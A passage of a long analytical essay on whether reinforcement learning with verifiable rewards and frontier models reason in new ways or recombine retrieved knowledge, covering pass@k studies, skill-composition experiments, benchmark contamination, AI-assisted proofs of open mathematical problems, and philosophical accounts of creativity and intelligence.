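Training may also need more time than most experiments give it. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps. It used a penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that the model could keep changing. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the ProRL researchers reported solutions that sampling from the base model could not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had initially struggled. Wen and colleagues say the ProRL team also acknowledged a decline in pass@k. Both descriptions can be true if the model learned to solve some kinds of problem and lost the ability to solve others, as in the example of A and B.

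Tu and colleagues reran NVIDIA's model under standard conditions. It averaged 45.6% on the 2024 AIME, against a reported 48.1%, and 33.9% on the 2025 AIME, against 33.3%. It scored 39.3% on Minerva, nearly nine points below the published figure, but six points above the published figure on another benchmark. These results broadly support the published single-attempt scores, but they do not test whether reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve problems it could not solve before.

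NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the model stopped improving or even began to get worse. The company's next method, BroRL, samples more answers to each question. Yue and colleagues had also found that raising the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 slightly improved their trained model at large k, though the base model still overtook it.

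### Learning to combine known functions

Even with better scoring, mathematics benchmarks leave doubt about whether a skill is new, because nobody outside the developer knows what the base model has already read. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills themselves. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function doubled each letter and another reversed the string, applying them in that order would turn "cat" into "ttaacc".

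Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the definitions of the functions and wrote worked examples. The researchers kept the correct examples, removed the definitions and trained the model on what remained, so that it had to remember what each function's name meant. In the second stage, the model practised on some of the functions without seeing any definitions. The researchers then tested it on combinations of functions that it had not practised in that stage.

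| Second stage | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| RLVR on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RLVR on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised on more than two. Practising single functions made it about 90% accurate on them but did not teach it to combine them. Imitating only correct answers to the same pairs did not teach it to combine functions either. Unlike RLVR, imitation never pushes a model away from its wrong answers.

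The skill carried over to Countdown, a task in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that already knew its basic operations reached 35% on the task's three-level problems after practising combinations only on strings. However, the model had not learned to combine perfectly. With 90% accuracy on each function and no other errors, it would have solved 73% of the three-function problems.

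Yuan and colleagues use these results to criticise the pass@k evidence. Where the base model already solves nearly every problem within 256 attempts, RLVR provides little pressure to learn anything and can only change which answers the model is most likely to give. On the harder combinations, where the base model almost never succeeded, RLVR raised pass@k substantially. They conclude that averaging over easy and hard problems can hide new skills.

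Repeated rounds of training could take this further. Practice on pairs raised the model's success rate on three-function problems from about 5% to 27%, which raises the chance that a group of eight answers contains a correct one from 34% to 92%. For four-function problems, that chance rises from 8% to 73%. Problems from which the model had learned almost nothing then become useful in the next round. In this way, RLVR could in principle reach solutions that the base model would never produce in any practical number of samples, using only familiar pieces.

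Other experiments disagree about how much of this RLVR can do by itself. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports experiments on modular-style arithmetic problems that chain several known calculations together. RLVR on chains of three to five parts greatly improved a model that had earlier imitated some two-part examples, but it did nothing for a model that knew the separate calculations and had seen no examples of chaining. The researchers note that this conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible explanation is that Llama was trained on a great deal of computer code, where functions inside functions are common, and so began with some ability to combine them.

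Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report a still narrower role for RLVR. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to write programs from a library of ARC grid operations. The models learned to combine operations from a handful of worked examples, provided that no shortcut could produce the same result. They did not learn this from ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts. RLVR preserved the skill but did not extend it to longer combinations, whereas Yuan and colleagues' models went from combining two functions to combining four.

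The choice of training problems explains part of the disagreement. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RLVR on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed when a problem needed two together. The training had included no combined problems, and Yuan and colleagues found the same failure when they also left them out. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while transfer in the other direction is weaker.

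How readily a model learns to combine skills also depends on the structure of the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked a model as it learned Countdown. The model learned to solve problems with more numbers than it had practised on and to build expressions with structures it had not seen. It mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before long nested ones, and some nested structures remained difficult.

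### New combinations and new methods

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* presents recombining familiar steps as the main source of RLVR's gains on unfamiliar tasks. Yuan and colleagues call such combinations new skills because they count a skill as new if it solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. The retrieval-plus-search account predicts the same result. Calling these skills new therefore obscures much of the disagreement, and a better test is a problem that no combination of practised methods can solve.

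In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70% on unseen combinations of familiar features, such as a moving box with gravity. It stayed near zero on qualitatively different kinds of motion, such as special repeating paths. *OMEGA* found similar results in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new strategy.

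These results count against the idea that RLVR constructs new methods, at least in the models tested. They are not conclusive, because a near-zero score can also mean that the model never had a first success to learn from. The successes on combinations are harder to dismiss. The researchers attribute them to how programming works, since a model can merge two pieces of a simulator without inventing another reasoning step.

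### Problems the base model never solves

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit directly by sorting problems by how often the current model solved them. The researchers gave five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 256 attempts per problem. They repeated this three times and recorded how many attempts each model needed.

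Ordinary RLVR hardly changed the limit of what the models could solve: pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points across the models and three mathematics benchmarks. Cai and colleagues attribute this to groups of answers that are all wrong, from which the model learns nothing. Problems just out of reach are the most likely to produce such groups.

To address this, they chose twenty problems in each of three rounds, ten that the model had solved only after dozens of attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve in 256 attempts. A stronger teacher model wrote detailed solutions, which the smaller model learned to imitate before RLVR continued. On average, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models.

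A few dozen worked solutions therefore did what RLVR alone had not. This fits the earlier distillation result and suggests that the model lacked a first successful example, rather than being held back by a fixed limit in the network. But the new approaches came from the teacher, so the experiment shows how a model can acquire a method it lacked, not that it can originate one. "Never solves" here means only that the model failed in 256 attempts.

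### Contaminated tests and random rewards

Many of these experiments use Qwen models and older mathematics benchmarks, a known problem because the models may have seen those benchmarks in training. Tu and colleagues tested this by giving models the first 80% of each problem and having them continue. A model that has not seen a problem usually cannot supply the missing text, let alone the answer. The table gives the share of problems for which the model still produced the right final answer.

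| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2% | 0% |
| Small Llama 3 model | 2.8% | 0% |

MATH-500 was public before these models were trained, and the 2025 AIME was newer. AIME problems are also much harder, which would lower the scores in the second column even without contamination. But difficulty cannot explain how the Qwen models answered more than half of a set of unfinished questions. The Qwen models are not simply better at completing unfinished questions, because they had no consistent advantage over Llama on a set of factual questions outside mathematics.

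Contamination can make RLVR seem to improve reasoning more than it does, or less. RLVR may raise a score by making memorised answers easier to retrieve, which readers may mistake for better reasoning. Memorised answers also raise the base model's pass@k, which makes it look as if RLVR had nothing to add. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, leaving little room for improvement. They found the same pattern with Llama and on recent programming problems, so their conclusion does not depend on that benchmark alone.

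The most striking case of sharpening comes from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability that produced the gain. The same training did little for Llama models.

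The researchers traced the effect to the rule that stops GRPO from changing a token's probability too far in one step. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but one at 85% never reaches its limit, because 20% more would be over 100%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code when solving problems, a habit associated with correct answers, and the random rewards made it more common. Yuan and colleagues chose a Llama model for their string functions partly because of such findings.

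Tu and colleagues propose three controls for claims about RLVR:

- Researchers should give the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts under the same settings, plot accuracy against the number of attempts, and repeat the test with at least three random seeds.
- They should report how often each model declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model judges the answers, they should check whether its verdicts change with the wording of its instructions.
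- They should test for memorised problems and include at least one benchmark that shows no sign of them.

Their reruns illustrate the first control. Open-RS3, a small model, averaged 30.9% on the 2024 AIME over 32 attempts per problem, while its developers had reported 46.7%. DAPO-Qwen-32B did slightly better than its reported 50%. Random seeds and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by three to five points.

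The second control matters because training can change how often a model answers. On a set of factual questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model left 1,136 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning left 103. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. The total number of correct answers could have risen even though the model became less accurate.

### From small open models to frontier systems

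Wen and colleagues note that most studies of RLVR stop at 32 billion parameters because larger experiments cost too much. The training runs are also short. The 450-step experiment by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 sampled answers, while even R1-Zero, a model from January 2025, used about 5.3 million in training.

Models of any size face the same basic obstacle: they learn nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. But a stronger base model will solve more problems at least occasionally, and a developer with more computing power can sample more answers to each question, so fewer problems will yield only wrong answers. A stronger model also begins with more skills to combine, so the gradual climb from two functions to four could go much further. ProRL's stalled progress suggests that such a climb may not continue indefinitely, though its model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

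The loss of breadth is less likely to carry over in full to frontier systems. It was clearest in a model trained for a long time on 2,000 problems of one kind, and frontier developers can use far more varied material. They also need not rely on RLVR alone. The olympiad model of Li and colleagues first learned by imitating a larger one, and Google DeepMind gave its 2025 system a collection of good solutions. A limit of RLVR alone therefore need not apply to systems that combine it with other sources of new methods.

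Yue and colleagues also suggest that a model can gather experience that its pretraining did not contain if it acts in an environment and sees the results. Their models instead wrote one answer and received one verdict. Tu and colleagues likewise caution that their findings may not apply to models that use tools or act over many steps.

Outsiders cannot compare frontier systems such as o3 with their base models when, as with o3, the base model has not been disclosed. The comparison would also provide little evidence about very long proofs, because a base model will almost never complete one by sampling, even if it can produce every step.

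## Does solving open mathematical problems rule out retrieval?

Outsiders cannot compare most frontier models with their base models, but they can see how the models do on problems that nobody has solved. Whoever sets an olympiad problem already has a solution, usually built from techniques that contestants study. A model cannot retrieve a solution to an open problem because none is known, although the literature may contain all the parts of one.

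This control works only if the problem really is open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the website erdosproblems.com tracks 1,179 Erdős conjectures, from minor curiosities to central questions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, replied that he marks a problem as open when he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that answered the ten questions. Weil, who had presented these retrieved results as discoveries, deleted his announcement. The searches did help Bloom correct his list.

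The mistake came to light quickly because GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. Such a mistake would be harder to spot if a model had been trained on a forgotten paper and reproduced its argument without citing it. One remedy is to ask research questions whose answers are not online. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* describes one such challenge, but the companies that took part had many mathematicians on staff and did not always publish their full exchanges with the models, so outsiders could not tell how much the models had done without human help. Another remedy is to look at problems so prominent that a published solution would almost certainly have been noticed.

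### The count in December 2026

AI systems made only modest contributions to open mathematical problems in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. This Google DeepMind system uses a language model to write programs and an automatic score to select which ones to keep. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, noted that an expert might have obtained any one of these results with enough work. AlphaEvolve relies almost entirely on retrieval and search, and its results were what one would expect from that combination.

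A year later, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* had asked whether the problems AI solved earlier were significant and how hard people had tried to solve them. A ranking by mentions partly answers both questions, since mathematicians seldom keep writing about a problem that nobody cares about or has attempted.

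The largest batch came from OpenAI on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The results completely settle 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42%, OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof, which software can check.

AI systems rely on counterexamples no more than people do. Counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's batch, the share is 78 out of 372, or 21%. Some sceptics had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. This would have supported the search account, because a system can often test a proposed counterexample directly, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

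### A faster algorithm from a 1981 identity

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) explains one of the new proofs in enough detail to distinguish its new parts from its old ones. Claude discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

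The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For −8, −3, 1, 5 and 7 the answer is yes, because −8 + 1 + 7 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had not lowered either exponent, so researchers hypothesized that neither could be lowered. They then showed that many other problems must also be hard if these hypotheses are true.

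The new algorithms have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, which refutes both hypotheses. For a list of a million numbers, the saving on 3SUM would be about 1% even if the new method had no extra overhead, so the result matters for theory but not for practice. Claude is very unlikely to have found a finished solution in an obscure paper, as GPT-5 had done with the Erdős problems, because such a paper would have overturned assumptions that a whole research field had been using.

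However, most of the method had already been published. Known reductions, which turn one problem into another, convert both problems into a question about triangles in a network. Researchers had used these reductions to argue that the triangle question was hard, since a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for 3SUM. Once someone finds a fast algorithm for the triangle question, the same reductions become part of an algorithm for the original problems.

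With slight changes, the reductions produce a network with two large groups of N points each and a small middle group of D points. For certain pairs of points, one from each large group, the algorithm has to count the middle points connected to both. These counts are entries in the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply long, thin matrices in 1982, using an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage had published the year before.

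Claude's algorithm modifies Coppersmith's so that it performs only the operations needed for the wanted entries. Suppose D is 10,000. The main theorem then allows up to 1% of the N² entries to be wanted, and the amounts of work, ignoring constant factors, are as follows:

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Calculate each wanted entry separately | 100 × N² |
| Calculate every entry with Coppersmith's algorithm | slightly more than N² |
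| Perform only the operations in Coppersmith's algorithm that the wanted entries need | 0.56 × N² |

In this case the theorem would apply only if N were at least 10⁷², which is another reason the algorithm has no immediate practical use.

Skipping unnecessary work rarely helps with fast matrix multiplication, because one intermediate result can contribute to many entries of the output. If 1% of the entries are wanted, scattered at random, an intermediate result that contributes to 300 entries is unnecessary only 5% of the time, while one that contributes to ten is unnecessary 90% of the time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this kind of pruning with other identities, including a well-known set by Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, and failed. Schönhage's older identity turned out to have the right structure for it.

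Researchers also had little reason to look there. They usually judge these algorithms by how large the middle group can be, as a power of N, before the whole product takes much more than N² steps. The best algorithms reach a power of 0.321, while the new one reaches only 0.12. It still succeeds because the triangle problem needs only some of the product's entries.

Later that month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared. Apart from the paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, it cites eight works, all published between 1981 and 2024. The earlier results it uses were therefore already available to everyone, including any model trained on the literature.

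The result is strong evidence against the retrieval-only account, since no stored procedure solved either problem. It fits retrieval plus search well, because a system could try the pruning idea on one published identity after another and calculate how much work remains each time. But the calculation for Schönhage's case could not be retrieved. It required a proof that few operations survive, which two experts who knew the field and had the same general plan had not found. If this is recombination, it includes working out a new argument about how the parts behave together.

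### What mathematicians made of the Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where his zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. The hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that the Lean proof ran to about 17 million lines. Specialists confirmed the next day that it proves Riemann's original statement without additional assumptions.

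Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, as saying in March that a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas. A new type of mathematics would be strong evidence that the system constructed new ideas, but a new connection would be a recombination of existing ones, however remote. The existence of a proof therefore does not by itself show whether the system constructed new ideas.

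An earlier result shows how valuable recombining familiar ideas can be. OpenAI's October batch included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and keeps the zeros out of a strip of fixed width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), said that a human who proved it would instantly win a Fields Medal. Yet Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), that the proof used many things people had "toyed with" but not put together.

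Keating at first thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some idea of why. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's proof of that version uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity can be detected by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

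Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts both existed already, but using a chain of that length in place of multiplicity is a much better candidate for a new idea than anything in the 3SUM algorithm. Alpöge singled it out as the line that would astonish his colleagues.

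Alpöge chose the direction and supplied the analogy, so the proof is evidence of what an expert and a model achieved together. Judgments about its originality are also still early. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that other people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, so its enormous original length is not a sign of depth.

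The Riemann result removes one doubt about the earlier results. A model that solves 372 of 4,000 problems might just be solving the famous ones that happen to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz points out that this doesn't explain the Riemann result, because the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance.

### Could search over known methods be enough?

A defender of the retrieval-plus-search explanation can accept that all these proofs are correct. People chose the problems and stated them precisely, and software can check whether a finished proof is valid. Mathematics also meets Chollet and colleagues' two conditions for success, which are good coverage in training and verifiable feedback. On this view, the models tried huge numbers of combinations of known methods until one passed the check.

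The first part of this reply is correct that solving problems people have posed is little evidence that a model can find questions worth asking. In an open letter, 28 Fields medallists warned that AI companies might close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Defector describes good conjectures as a limited resource that mathematicians replenish by struggling with old ones. But whether a solution contains a new idea doesn't depend on who posed the problem. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would also have started from Riemann's statement.

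Being able to check each step does not explain how a system finds a proof. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a mathematician could make 100 valid moves at each point. There are then 10⁴⁰ valid sequences, nearly all of which fail to prove the theorem. A search can succeed only if something guides it towards the few that do, and an open problem has no known proof to guide it.

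The searches were also fairly short. OpenAI's model used an average of about three hours of computation per solution, measured by the equivalent use of the company's public models, and it mostly worked from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens. The average excludes failures, but if each of those took as long, OpenAI spent about 32 hours and 11 million to 215 million tokens per solved problem. The number of tokens o3's larger run used on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle falls within that range. This is too little computation to find solutions by blindly trying combinations, so the model must have learned to judge which ideas were promising.

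A model could have learned during training which steps are likely to help, since published mathematics is full of examples of steps that did. Retrieval plus search could therefore still explain how a model solves an open problem, but only if it depends mostly on this learned judgment, applied to problems nobody has solved.

Other people's use of the results provides further evidence. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946. *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning*, an article by the mathematician Trefor Bazett, reports that within a week human researchers had adapted the counterexample's central technique to settle another significant problem, the sum-product conjecture. A trick that happened to work once would have been less useful to them. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the theoretical computer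 scientist Scott Aaronson writes that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's October papers could likewise do all sorts of new things with those ideas.

*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), from the Czech technology site Root.cz, makes the stronger claim that AI is apparently creating general mathematical tools as well as solving single problems. The claim concerns a group of results from late November, including the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, 2.25, and separate proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which expressions are hard to calculate. Many of the results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers in any number of dimensions. However, tensor geometry was already an active field, so the framework could be an extension of existing tools. Its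 reuse is evidence against lucky trial and error but not against skilful recombination, because a good combination of old ideas can be as reusable as a new idea.

The failures could be more informative than the successes. OpenAI has not said which of its 4,000 problems the model could not solve. If people later solve some of them, mathematicians could see what those solutions needed. If the model works by retrieval plus search, it should have failed mostly where a solution required a concept missing from the literature. That prediction would be wrong if the failures were spread evenly or depended only on the length of the proof.

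### The invention gap

The ARC Prize Foundation takes a position close to the deflationary one. According to Faisal, its December 2026 announcement says that frontier AI can exhaustively work through open problems once people have formalised them. It attributes the Riemann proof to the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, such as planning and exploration. The foundation thinks there is still an "invention gap", meaning that models can apply known ideas but can't come up with the new ones that some tasks require.

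The word "exhaustively" is hard to reconcile with three hours of computation per solution. The Riemann proof is also an awkward example, because Claude's chain of theta lifts may be the kind of idea that the foundation says is missing.

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test for invention and hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The designers of such a test could control what a model has had a chance to learn by creating an artificial world with its own rules, much as Yuan and colleagues did by inventing string functions. Research mathematics doesn't allow this control. Models have read most published mathematics, so it may take experts years to establish whether an idea in a proof is new.

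Test designers will still have to make sure that known ideas are not enough to solve their tasks. If they can write an answer key, they have solved the task themselves, possibly with concepts that models also have. If they leave the tasks open-ended, they need a way to judge originality. Companies may also train on similar tasks once the format is public, as Anthropic may have done with ARC-AGI-3.

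Researchers could also test existing proofs for invention by checking whether a model trained before a proof appeared can supply its decisive step. For the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic could give Claude's base model Alpöge's simpler setting and the obstacle with multiplicity, and count how many attempts it needs to suggest a chain of √X theta lifts.

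## Is retrieval plus search an alternative to reasoning or a description of it?

Suppose researchers ran that test and Claude's base model did suggest the chain of theta lifts. Some mathematicians would conclude that Claude had only combined things it already knew, and others would reply that mathematicians reason this way too. The two groups could agree on every detail of how the proof came about and still disagree about whether retrieval plus search is an alternative to reasoning or a description of it.

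### The argument from stored pieces

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. The pieces a model uses, such as facts, operations and proof techniques, come from its training data.
2. Search combines these pieces, and a check keeps the combinations that work.
3. Combining stored pieces is not novel reasoning.
4. High scores on ARC-AGI and olympiad problems are therefore not evidence of novel reasoning.

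Experiments can test whether the pieces of a model's solutions come from training and whether the model finds those solutions by search. Both claims are plausible for ARC puzzles, which require only a few basic concepts, and for the olympiad problems that AI systems solved in 2025, most of which can be solved with standard techniques. But no experiment can show that combining stored pieces is not novel reasoning, because that is a judgment about what the term should cover.

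The same judgment applies to people. A student who solves an olympiad problem has learned the lemmas from books, tries several of them and checks the result. If that is not novel reasoning, very few people have ever done any. A sceptic can accept this and reserve the term for rare achievements, but then a lack of novel reasoning does not distinguish models from ordinary people. A sceptic who rejects it has to say what people do besides combining what they know.

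Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that the scores are not evidence of novel reasoning, not that models are incapable of it.

### Human problem solving as search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, thought that people solve problems by searching. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), they say that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. This could almost describe LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati's group proposed nearly fifty years later to make up for what it saw as language models' inability to reason.

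Newell and Simon give the example of solving AX + B = CX + D for X. A poor generator would try one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the target form, X = some number, and removes the differences by subtracting CX from both sides, then B, and dividing by A − C. It reaches the answer without any wrong steps, and Newell and Simon credit it with considerable intelligence. Chollet used almost the same equation as an example of a stored procedure. The two descriptions are compatible, because the generator stores the permitted moves and chooses the next one by comparing the equation with the goal.

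Their account also treats retrieval as compatible with intelligence. Chess programs of the time examined up to a million branches, whereas grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. A master can recognise about 50,000 patterns on the board and associates each one with possible moves. Stored knowledge replaces search, so the measure of intelligence is how well a system chooses what to try next, not how much it searches. By that standard, the 1,024 samples in o3's larger run made up for a generator that often chose badly.

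Newell and Simon presented this as a hypothesis. Their evidence included programs modelled on what people said while thinking aloud, and they relied partly on the lack of equally specific rival theories. If they were right, saying that combining stored pieces is not reasoning would exclude most human reasoning. But two systems that both search can still differ greatly in what they can find.

They also described a case that their account explained less well. A chessboard has 64 squares, and 32 tiles of two squares each can cover it. If someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 tiles cover the rest? One could try every arrangement, but it is better to notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every tile covers one square of each colour, so 31 tiles cannot cover the board.

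The hard part is thinking of colours at all. Newell and Simon suggested that this may also be a search, through possible ways of representing the problem instead of possible arrangements, but they called the idea largely unexplored. Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, which both companies' models failed to solve, required a similar change, from thinking about tiles to thinking about sequences. If retrieval plus search leaves out part of human reasoning, that part may well be finding new ways to represent a problem.

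### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | Someone links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | William Harvey describes the heart as a pump |
| Exploration | Someone finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules | A composer writes a new piece in an established style |
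| Transformation | Someone changes or drops a rule, so that previously impossible ideas become possible | Kekulé proposes that benzene is a ring, when chemists had assumed that such molecules were open strings of carbon atoms |

Under the sceptical argument, combination doesn't count, and neither does exploration if its rules come from training. That standard would exclude most of science. Boden writes that the vast majority of original work by professional scientists and artists is exploratory, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. She also thought combination was the hardest of the three for a computer. A program can produce endless new combinations, but picking out the valuable ones takes rich knowledge of the world, which no AI system had in 2009. Language models now have much of that knowledge.

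A sceptic could instead say that only transformation counts. But Boden admits there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial rule change makes new things possible. Somebody has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental.

*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) makes Boden's scheme more precise by separating the rules that define a space of ideas from the strategy for searching it. An idea can then be in the space but very hard to reach, and Wiggins points out that finding it may matter more than many transformations of the space. Claude's 3SUM algorithm fits this description because it relies on a published identity that two experts had not managed to use.

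Wiggins also holds that transformation is itself a search, through possible rules instead of possible ideas. Boden replies that transformation changes some of the original rules, while exploration leaves them unchanged. This distinction does not show that search cannot produce transformation. Rings were a familiar shape when Kekulé proposed one for benzene, and a program that listed the assumptions of chemistry and changed them one at a time might have reached the same idea.

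"Novel reasoning" can therefore mean at least three things. In the loosest sense, reasoning is novel if the solution as a whole was missing from the training data, even if it only combines known pieces. In a stricter sense, the model must also supply a piece that training did not provide. In the strictest sense, it must change the rules about what can count as a solution. The sceptical argument fails if the term is used in the loosest sense, because a new combination counts by definition. It can succeed only if the term is used in one of the stricter senses, and its proponents still have to show that the model supplied no new piece and changed no rule.

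Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) describes the deepest creativity as thinking something that one's existing ways of thinking did not allow. Open mathematical problems test whether a result is new in history, which is fairly easy to check, but the dispute about models is over whether an idea goes beyond what training gave them. If a model rediscovered an old theorem after the key concept had been carefully excluded from its training data, that would be better evidence on this point than many solutions to open problems.

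### The lookup machine

Test scores measure behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the person's next remark, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it repeats this process until the hour ends. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are always sensible.

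He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. But if a machine had general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own even though people had built it, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the child's parents.

Block's reason for withholding credit applies to a model that fetches a finished proof from an old paper, but not to one that combines parts of several papers into a new proof. The people who supplied the parts cannot deserve all the credit for a proof that nobody had thought of. Block says a machine needs a certain richness of information processing to be intelligent, but he does not define that richness, so his argument cannot settle whether such a model has enough of it.

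*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) objects that Block's machine reveals its lack of intelligence through its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. This objection is hard to reconcile with Block's assumption that every reply is sensible, although a conversation that ran past the planned hour would expose the machine.

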